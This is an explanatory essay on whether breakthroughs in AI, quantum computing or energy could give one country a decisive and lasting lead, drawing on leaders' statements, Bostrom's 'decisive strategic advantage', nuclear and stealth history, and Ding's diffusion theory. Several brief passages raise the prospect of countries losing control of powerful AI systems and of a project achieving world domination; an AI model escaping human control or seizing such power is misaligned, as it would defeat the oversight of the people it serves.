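# Whether a breakthrough in AI, quantum computing or energy could give one country a decisive and lasting lead

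## What a decisive and lasting lead would be

New technology has often changed which countries hold the most power, and governments fund research partly to get ahead of their rivals. Many political leaders and heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now go much further and claim that the first country to reach a certain breakthrough will hold power over the others for decades. They most often mean a breakthrough in advanced AI. People make similar claims about quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and about new energy sources such as nuclear fusion.

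Much policy depends on whether a breakthrough could give one country a decisive and lasting lead. If it could, coming second would be worth very little, and a government might reasonably accept large risks to come first, such as weaker safety testing or a confrontation with its main rival. If it could not, the government would be taking those risks for a temporary advantage.

### The claim as leaders make it

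On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). This is close to a tautology, because he did not say what winning consists of. At a White House event later that month he added that the race has a winner and a loser and no second place, but he named neither a date nor a condition for victory, according to MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

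Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had already described higher stakes. He told an audience in Washington on 8 September that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and the large American defence budget would not protect the country. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Trump was arguing against regulation and Bessent, apparently, against local opposition, and neither offered a reasoned forecast.

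Jay Clayton makes a milder claim. In October, Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him more fully, saying that coming second raises the dangers from known and unknown adversaries and that coming first leaves the country better able to deal with them. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reported that, after the Force's first meeting, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors the United States must stay ahead of.

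Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most specific warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that mostly argues for slowing AI development. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) reprints and disputes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argued that Chinese projects would neglect the risk of losing control of their systems, and that if they kept control anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI development but still held that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He has an interest in the matter, because he supports export controls that hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though that does not settle whether he is right.

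In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Windows Central). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains the mechanism in more detail. A country with more compute (the computing hardware and running time used to train and operate AI systems) can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, and its models then help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks that with tighter export controls the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, because it expects the contest to continue.

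Chinese officials do not publicly make the same claim in reverse. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered Amodei's essay by calling for cooperation and condemning "fearmongering". The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry, and a senior security official wrote that "certain nations" use their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank and not a government spokesman, was blunter in remarks relayed by NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He said China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, and pointed to Chinese control of rare earths as a means of preventing it. Both sides therefore assume that a country ahead in AI could do real harm to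 those behind it, and each concludes that the other must not get ahead.

Almost nobody in this exchange defines the lead. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asked what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. The United States might own the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese one might beat it in October. In his view, a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. He gives the example of a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems can neither detect the attack nor recover from it, which would be a serious advantage whatever the general rankings showed.

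### Breakthroughs, and what comes after them

A **breakthrough** is a discovery or first working system that makes possible something no country could do before. It does not include the later spread and use of the technology, which other countries may do better.

A **first-mover advantage** is a gain from being first, and it may fade. For example, the first company to sell a new drug has one until its patent runs out. Clayton's remark is about a first-mover advantage and does not imply that the advantage would last for decades.

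Economists call a technology a **general-purpose technology** if many sectors can use it and it keeps improving for a long time. Electricity is the standard example. Most people who expect AI to transform the world assume that it is one too. Such a technology can bring large gains, but only as thousands of firms and public bodies change how they work.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions also require it to work without supervision or at an affordable price, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may mean different things by the term. **Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields.

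The US government has recently made that last word ambiguous. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, and that Trump has said he is banning the older term. In Shenzhen in November, he said his country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He was referring to existing systems, not claiming that anyone had built a machine that outclasses humanity.

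A discovery does not by itself make a country powerful, and another country may be the one that gains power from it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, but the United States had the first bomb, in July 1945, after an industrial effort that Germany never matched. Bauschard makes the same point about Amodei's drones, arguing that before a better model becomes a better air force, someone has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

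Anthropic disputes how long this takes, arguing in its paper that a government controlling a model with a new capability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms could deploy that capability "in weeks, not years". Both positions can be right, depending on the capability. An attack on computer networks needs little beyond the model and the hardware to run it, and new software can improve drones that an army already owns. But building a hundred thousand more drones depends on manufacturing, where a lead in models helps much less. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it lists domestic adoption and global distribution alongside model intelligence as fronts of the competition and acknowledges that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by adopting slightly weaker systems faster.

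### Three strengths of lead

The weakest kind of lead is a **useful edge**. The country ahead earns more, spies better or fights somewhat more effectively, but its rivals can still refuse its demands. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on such an edge, because he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

**Primacy among great powers** is a much larger lead. One country has more combined military and economic strength than any other, writes many of the rules and usually gets its way in disputes. The other great powers survive, keep their own armed forces and can still make a war against them ruinous. Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, claimed something like this at a White House meeting in March 2026, when he said the leader in AI would emerge as the pre-eminent military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China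 and Europe on energy*.

The strongest kind of lead is a **decisive strategic advantage**, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could have this advantage without using it. The "other advantages" might include money, territory or allies. The holder could also be a company rather than a country, because Bostrom had in mind any project that builds the first superintelligence.

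The public statements describe leads of very different strengths. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" is literally true only if China would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the American nuclear arsenal would still matter a great deal against a China with mere primacy. Amodei's picture of democracies under military domination lies somewhere between primacy and a decisive strategic advantage, depending on whether the dominated countries could still deter an attack. Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest, which fits a useful edge or primacy but not a decisive strategic advantage, since a country that could dominate the whole world would already have won.

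A decisive lead has to mean at least primacy. A country that made the best machine tools for forty years would have a lasting lead but not a decisive one, because it would gain no power to command anyone. A lasting lead has to continue for at least two decades. A lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models could therefore count as lasting only if something extended it or the leader used the time to gain another kind of advantage. Bostrom's higher standard is complete domination, which includes the ability to prevent any challenger from arising and so has no natural end. Thirty years of primacy would be decisive and lasting in the ordinary sense but would fall well short of his standard.

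### The four conditions

For a breakthrough to produce such a lead, four conditions must all hold:

1. The gap at the start is wide enough. The leader can do something important that its rivals cannot, by a margin that matters outside the laboratory.
2. The leader has a way to turn the gap into power, whether military, economic or political.
3. Rivals are unable to copy, counter or stop it in time. Copying means building the same thing, countering means finding a cheaper defence, and stopping means interfering through sabotage, blockade or war before the leader is ready.
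4. The leader is able to keep its position for decades.

The fourth condition differs from the third because a leader can lose its position through its own failures, such as overspending, driving away its allies or falling into political turmoil at home. A country that leads in AI might also lose control of the technology. Bauschard asks why, if AI became powerful enough to override every other source of national strength, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei devotes most of the same September essay to that danger.

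A country can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had just used them in war, so it met the first two conditions, but its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain in 1850 was the leading industrial economy and stayed near the top for decades, but it never had the means to dominate the other great powers, so its lead was lasting but not decisive in Bostrom's sense.

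The whole claim can be unlikely even if each of its four conditions is fairly likely. Suppose each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, meaning that knowing whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. At 0.8 each, the chance is still only 0.41, and each would need a probability of about 0.84 for even odds. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

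But the four conditions are not independent, and this can change the result considerably. The chance that all four hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI rapidly improves itself, and each condition independently has a 0.9 chance of holding. In the other it does not, and each has a 0.5 chance. Averaged over the two worlds, each condition still has a 0.7 chance, but the chance that all four hold is 0.36, compared with 0.24 if they were independent overall. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 0.7. This is why the argument about self-improving AI is so important. Rapid self-improvement could by itself widen the gap, supply the means of power and keep rivals from catching up.

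Multiplying probabilities is also easy to misuse. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into ten steps and giving each a modest probability, without accounting for later steps becoming likelier once earlier ones have happened. The estimate for the second condition has to cover every way of meeting it, since a leader that fails to turn its gap into military power may still meet the condition through its economy.

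Dependence between the conditions can also work against the leader. A very wide gap frightens rivals and gives them more reason to interfere while they still can. If the chance that rivals fail to copy, counter or stop the leader drops from 0.7 to 0.4 once the first two conditions hold, the product falls from 0.24 to about 0.14. Speed has a similar drawback. If an army can field new software within weeks, so can a rival that steals or imitates it.

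## How long past military leads lasted

Military history is useful for testing the third condition, that rivals cannot copy, counter or stop the leader in time, because historians can usually date when the first rival built the same weapon. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists such dates in a table of technology races that covers nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and spaceflight. He wanted to compare the gaps between rivals with the time an AI project might take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A project with a one-year lead would finish before its nearest rival started if the process took days or weeks, but the lead would matter little if it took decades.

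### The dates

The table below takes four races from Bostrom's list and adds two that are not on it, HMS *Dreadnought* and stealth aircraft.

| Technology | First country | Next country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | almost 3 years |
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
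| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | under 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

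Two of these lags depend heavily on which weapons are treated as equivalent. Bostrom dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, calls the device of August 1953 an intermediate type and puts the first true Soviet superbomb in November 1955, so the lag was either nine months or three years. The stealth lag can be measured from the F-117, the American attack aircraft of 1983, or from the F-22, the much more capable fighter of 2005. China's J-20 came 12 years after the F-22, and some analysts deny that it is as good.

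In five of the six rows, the follower reached the same milestone within about five years, well short of the two decades that a lasting lead requires. But a first test or squadron is only the start of a military force, and the American nuclear monopoly shows how much can happen, or fail to happen, before that force is built.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs, and it made very few at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official US totals. The Soviet figures are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprinted. Its US figures are well above the official totals, so its Soviet figures deserve some caution too.

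| Year | American weapons | Combined yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |

A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had about a seventieth of that force, and the whole American arsenal of 1947 equaled about twenty Hiroshima bombs.

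Very few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had in the late 1940s. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that he could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that even President Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947. Military planners then thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the armed forces lacked the parts for anything like that number and had too few trained teams to assemble the few bombs they had.

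The bombs were also hard to deliver. The Air Force modified only 65 B-29 bombers to carry them, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*. The B-29 and its successor, the B-50, could not reach Soviet targets from the continental United States and were too slow to escape jet interceptors, according to Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36*. Crews were out of practice. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his bombers on a simulated night raid against Dayton, Ohio, and by his own account not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed.

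In May 1949 a committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, the war plan that followed assumed that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe anyway. The allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, bomb from there, and fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. Hiroshima had given a misleading impression of what a few bombs could do, because by August 1945 Japan had already lost its navy and could barely defend its own skies. Against a large continental power with an undefeated army, the United States started with a wide lead in atomic weapons but had only a weak way of turning it into power.

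Stalin signed the decree for a crash programme to build an atomic bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the programme, preferred a design that was known to work, and the first Soviet device was a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

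Even with the stolen drawings, Soviet engineers had to find uranium ore, build a reactor, and produce and extract plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Holloway notes that they tested their bomb twenty months later than the government's target. They did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949. Soviet physicists also designed a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951. In his earlier book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that without the spies the Soviet Union could still have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven.

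The first Soviet atomic test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. That error matters for any argument about using a lead while it lasts, because a government that expects its monopoly to continue well into the 1950s has little reason to act quickly in 1948.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could strike with its own bombs. The military historian Gian Gentile found that this idea, called preventive war, became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration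 disowned him.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that lead to attack the Soviet Union. NSC 68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in early 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because an American attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States let the opportunity pass. The small American stockpile explains much of this restraint, as do the prospect of losing Western Europe in the war that would have followed and the reluctance of a country that had just demobilized to start another war.

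Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows that some American leaders took preventive war seriously. After 1949 officials understood that their nuclear superiority would shrink every year, and talk of acting before it disappeared reached the highest level. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered, in a memorandum to his Secretary of State, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. He decided against it. A country that knows its lead is temporary has a motive to use it, and the United States came closer to doing so than the peaceful outcome suggests.

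**Political effects of the American atomic monopoly.** Holloway argues that the atomic bomb made Stalin harder to deal with, though Truman had expected it to help. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, a month after Nagasaki, Soviet diplomats took a tough line where the Americans had hoped for compromise. The Soviet Union still had no atomic bomb when it installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29s to Europe as a signal, but they had not been modified to carry atomic weapons.

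The nuclear monopoly still brought real gains. It gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, most importantly in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, even though they had sent most of their army home. Holloway also thinks it made Soviet policy more cautious. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because nobody can observe the crises that Stalin chose not to start. If it was large, a handful of bombs helped keep half a continent out of Soviet control. But the monopoly gave Truman no control over Soviet conduct in the countries that the Red Army already held.

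The United States kept a large lead in the number of nuclear weapons long after its monopoly ended, but this lead had much the same limits. In 1950 it had about sixty times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet China entered the Korean War against American troops that November. American officials studied using the bomb in Korea and found few good targets, strong opposition from allies and a risk of widening the war. Eisenhower later claimed that his nuclear threats brought about the armistice of 1953. Holloway, using Russian archives, gives more weight to Stalin's death that March.

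The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues from this history that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance to be achievable or safe. The paper opposes the current administration's nuclear build-up. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that presidents and their advisers could be more tempted by superiority in private than the paper suggests, though the paper and Trachtenberg agree on what presidents finally did.

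### Stealth and precision weapons

The American lead in stealth and precision weapons lasted several times as long. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that reflect very little radar energy back to the enemy. Precision weapons steer themselves to a target, for example by following a laser beam or satellite signals. The United States used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, put the F-117 stealth aircraft into service in 1983 and combined the two against Iraq in 1991.

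In the 1991 Gulf War, after nearly six weeks of bombing, the coalition's ground offensive drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours. Enemy action killed roughly 150 Americans in the whole war. A commentary in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, argued that the new weapons had been used under nearly ideal conditions, against a heavily armed but outnumbered country whose technology was a generation behind. That caution is fair, because a war against a weak opponent can't show how much of an advantage the same weapons would have given the United States against the Soviet Union.

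According to CNAS (2019), a Washington defence think tank, the United States then had decisive conventional superiority over regional adversaries for more than two decades. It adds that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but that China might. Measured from the F-117's entry into service to the J-20's, the United States held its lead in stealth aircraft for about three decades, which is long enough to count as lasting.

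The American lead in stealth may not have been decisive. The United States was dominant among the great powers after 1991 because the Soviet Union had collapsed, chiefly for economic and political reasons, and not because of stealth. The United States also could not freely use its military superiority against nuclear-armed states. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent weapons but kept its own forces out to avoid a war with a nuclear power.

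The American lead in precision weapons won battles against weaker countries more reliably than it won wars. American forces helped to topple the Taliban within about two months in 2001 and reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. They then faced insurgents in both countries who hid among civilians, planted roadside bombs and offered few useful targets for guided bombs. More than 4,000 American service members died in Iraq, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Precision weapons could destroy the targets that American forces identified, but they were of limited use in deciding who would govern Afghanistan.

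An opponent could shoot down a stealth aircraft without having stealth technology of its own. In 1999 a Serbian battery brought down an F-117 with a missile of 1960s design. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli acknowledge that Russia and China both examined the wreckage, in the second part of their essay in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The basic physics of stealth had also been in print since 1962. Yet 20 years after the crash, the Gillis wrote that nobody had matched American stealth aircraft.

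### Why some leads last longer than others

The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb in four years using stolen drawings. China took decades to produce a stealth fighter, even though it had the wreck of an American stealth aircraft to study and a large espionage effort. There are two theories about why such times differ.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a country can adopt a new way of fighting only if it can pay for it and its armed forces can make the changes in recruiting, training and operations it requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A state that cannot pay may look for an ally that has the weapon, while one whose generals resist the changes may buy the equipment and get little from it.

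Horowitz's theory is useful because the money and the organizational change that an innovation requires vary separately. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but fit fairly easily into an existing air force, so several rich or determined states acquired them. Carrier warfare is expensive and also requires a navy to learn new skills, with pilots, deck crews and escorts practising together for years. The United States has had by far the largest carrier force since 1945, and China commissioned its first carrier only in 2012, ninety years after Japan had one. Horowitz also applies the theory to suicide terrorism, which costs almost nothing but which established groups find hard to adopt.

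Critics have disputed his measure of organizational flexibility. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, they objected that he inferred the flexibility of terrorist groups from their age, and argued that size would be a better guide. Flexibility is the hardest part of the theory to observe. Analysts can look up a defence budget, but they often learn that an army was unable to change only after it has failed to.

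Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a leader's weapons helps latecomers only if their existing industry can turn foreign designs into working weapons and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They argue that both conditions became much rarer as weapons grew more complex. They disagree with the many scholars of international relations who had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes.

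Combat aircraft have become far more complex. They had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screw heads that protrude by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. Much of the knowledge needed to build these aircraft is tacit, which means that people acquire it by experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across large teams, so a rival can learn only a fraction of it from a single defector or a stolen set of files.

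Stolen information is not always enough to copy a military technology. A spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Even the United States struggled to make more of Fogbank, a material in its own naval warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recreating it took ten years and more than $90 million.

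In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, which had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had obstructed German research on the turbines that drove the new ships. Germany still copied the design within three to five years and improved on parts of it. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hitting.

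China, by contrast, had almost every advantage in imitating the F-22. Its economy had grown by about 3,000 per cent since 1991, against 88 per cent for Germany in the years before Jutland, and its military spending had risen roughly tenfold. It had foreign partners, bought foreign aircraft to take apart and stole data on a scale that was not possible in Tirpitz's time. Gilli and Gilli concluded that, twenty years after the programme began, China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one. They point in particular to jet engines, which Chinese industry had struggled with even for older aircraft.

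Robert Farley, a specialist in naval and air power, disputed the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had the idea first, so Germany was not copying a radical invention. He thinks precision munitions, which have spread to many countries, are the better modern parallel. He points out that legal barriers such as export controls and non-proliferation treaties slow imitation, so it is hard to tell how much of a long lag is due to complexity. The Gillis defended the original comparison in the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

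Farley is right that two cases cannot separate these causes. The Chinese case is also weaker now, because Gilli and Gilli assessed the J-20 as it was in 2018, and China has since built it in large numbers and fitted Chinese engines. Claims that China has overtaken the West have weaker evidence behind them. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece, opens with Pakistani boasts about shooting down Indian aircraft, which are poor evidence of how a J-20 would fare against an F-22. Complexity seems to have extended the US lead by perhaps one or two decades in stealth fighters and by very little in guided bombs.

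The battleship race also shows that a country can lose a technical lead quickly and still stay superior for a long time. Germany had matched *Dreadnought* by about 1910, but Britain kept command of the sea because that command depended on having more shipyards and spending more on its navy, rather than on its technical lead. Britain brought 28 modern battleships to Jutland against Germany's 16.

### What a list of races leaves out

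A table of technology races is subject to selection bias, because a technology counts as a race only if at least two countries pursued it. The table leaves out leads that nobody could challenge, such as that of European armies with machine guns over African armies that had no way to make them, which ended in conquest. It also leaves out leads that rivals did not know about, such as Allied codebreaking in the Second World War, which the British government kept secret for almost thirty years. Both omissions make the typical lead look shorter than it was.

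The length of a military lead depends on the milestone used to measure it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it could not reliably strike American cities until the second half of the 1950s. The American lead lasted more than a decade if it is measured by the ability to deliver a nuclear attack.

Lists of military innovations tend to make leads look longer than they usually were, because the people who compile them remember the dramatic weapons and forget the many that rivals copied almost at once. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used it at Loos five months later. A complete list would contain hundreds of such cases, and the median lag would probably be short.

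The four races taken from Bostrom's table are not independent evidence either. The same two superpowers ran all of them within thirty years, and both had huge research establishments and believed their survival was at stake. That makes the table a poor guide to how military technology spreads in general, but a better one to a contest between two large, rich countries already spending heavily on the same technology. In these four races, the follower took between four months and about five years to match the leader.

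## Past industrial revolutions and the spread of technology

Britain's economic strength kept it ahead at sea after Germany had copied *Dreadnought*. Economic strength outlasts any single weapon, so a breakthrough might give a country a lasting lead by making its whole economy more productive than its rivals'. The industrial revolutions since the late eighteenth century are the best evidence on whether this happens, but scholars draw opposite lessons from them.

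### Two theories

According to leading-sector theory, a country becomes the leading economic power by getting ahead in a new, fast-growing industry and keeping most of the innovations in that industry for itself. The usual examples are cotton textiles in Britain, chemicals in Germany and consumer electronics in Japan. The historian Paul Kennedy did much to popularize the theory, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a book review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

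In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects this account. He argues that no country can monopolize a general-purpose technology such as electricity, because too many people elsewhere find uses for it. He says the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology fastest through its own economy, even if another country invented it. In a podcast interview, ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he named four differences between his theory and the one he rejects.

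| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| What puts a country ahead | Inventing or selling the technology first | Spreading it fastest among users at home |
| Where productivity rises | In one or a few new industries | In most of the economy |
| Which institutions matter | Elite research, star inventors, secrecy | Broad engineering education and training |

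Leading-sector theory implies that speed and secrecy are valuable, because the inventor's advantage is greatest at the start. If Ding is right, rivals have years to learn the technology before it makes anyone much richer, so the third condition, that they cannot catch up in time, is hard to meet. His theory makes a quick lead unlikely, but a lead built slowly, by training hundreds of thousands of engineers and reorganizing factories, would be durable because rivals cannot copy that work by spying.

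### Britain, 1780 to 1840

The spinning jenny and the water frame, which mechanized cotton spinning, date from the 1760s. British industrial output and total factor productivity (what an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) took decades to start rising steeply, according to a favourable review of Ding's book in The Republic, whereas leading-sector theory implies that growth should have jumped soon after the inventions. Cotton production surged, but Wellisz reports that textiles contributed only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income per head.

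Ding credits Britain's lead to iron machinery and the factory system, which many industries adopted. France and the Netherlands also had able inventors, and France had better elite engineering schools. But Britain had more ordinary mechanics who understood machines well enough to install, repair and adapt them. Many learned at evening lectures and in mechanics' institutes, which taught applied science to working men.

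Other historians put more weight on Britain's cheap coal. Ding answers that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery began to spread, but did not use the machinery as widely. His argument is weaker for France, where coal was expensive and wages were low, so machines saved factory owners less money. Cotton also mattered more than its share of growth suggests, because it made up nearly half of British exports in the 1830s and helped pay for imported food and raw materials. Even so, the timing fits Ding's theory better.

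### The United States, 1870 to 1914

Germany dominated world production of synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the late nineteenth century, and American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. But Germany never overtook Britain in total factor productivity, whereas the United States did.

Ding's explanation is that Americans were better at applying chemistry across industries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other schools turned processes that many industries shared into a new discipline, chemical engineering, whose graduates could work in oil refining or food preservation as easily as in dyes. American factories also adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let ordinary workers assemble goods that had once needed skilled fitting by hand.

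Electricity shows why this kind of change is slow. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines in much the same layout. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the whole factory around the flow of work. Ding estimates that the electric dynamo took about four decades to bring wide benefits to the American economy.

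This long delay is a problem for his case. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, when the United States had almost caught up with Britain in output per head. Electrification helped the United States pull further ahead, but it came too late to explain how the country caught up. Machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American arms makers had developed before the Civil War, fit the dates much better.

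### Japan's failed challenge

In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry, and many American officials expected it to become the leading economic power. Leading-sector theory supported that forecast. But Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s, while American productivity growth picked up.

Japan's productivity grew about as fast as America's in industries that made computers and communications equipment, but much more slowly in industries that used the equipment heavily, as Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. Japan had kept its lead in making the new machines, but American banks, shops and offices got more out of them. Ding connects this to America's larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

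Japan also suffered a collapse in property and share prices and a long banking crisis in those years, which would have hurt growth whatever its firms did with computers. The comparison between industries partly addresses this problem, since a general slump should have held back electronics makers too. But the crash may have hurt banks and retailers more than exporters.

### The statistical test and the objections

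Ding also tested part of his theory using data on computer adoption in advanced and emerging economies since the 1990s. Countries with a wider base of software engineering education tended to adopt computers more fully, which supports the claim that broad training speeds up diffusion. However, countries that train many engineers also tend to be well governed and open to trade, and statistical controls can only partly separate those causes. The data also do not test his larger claim that faster diffusion makes a country a leading power, which still rests on a handful of historical cases.

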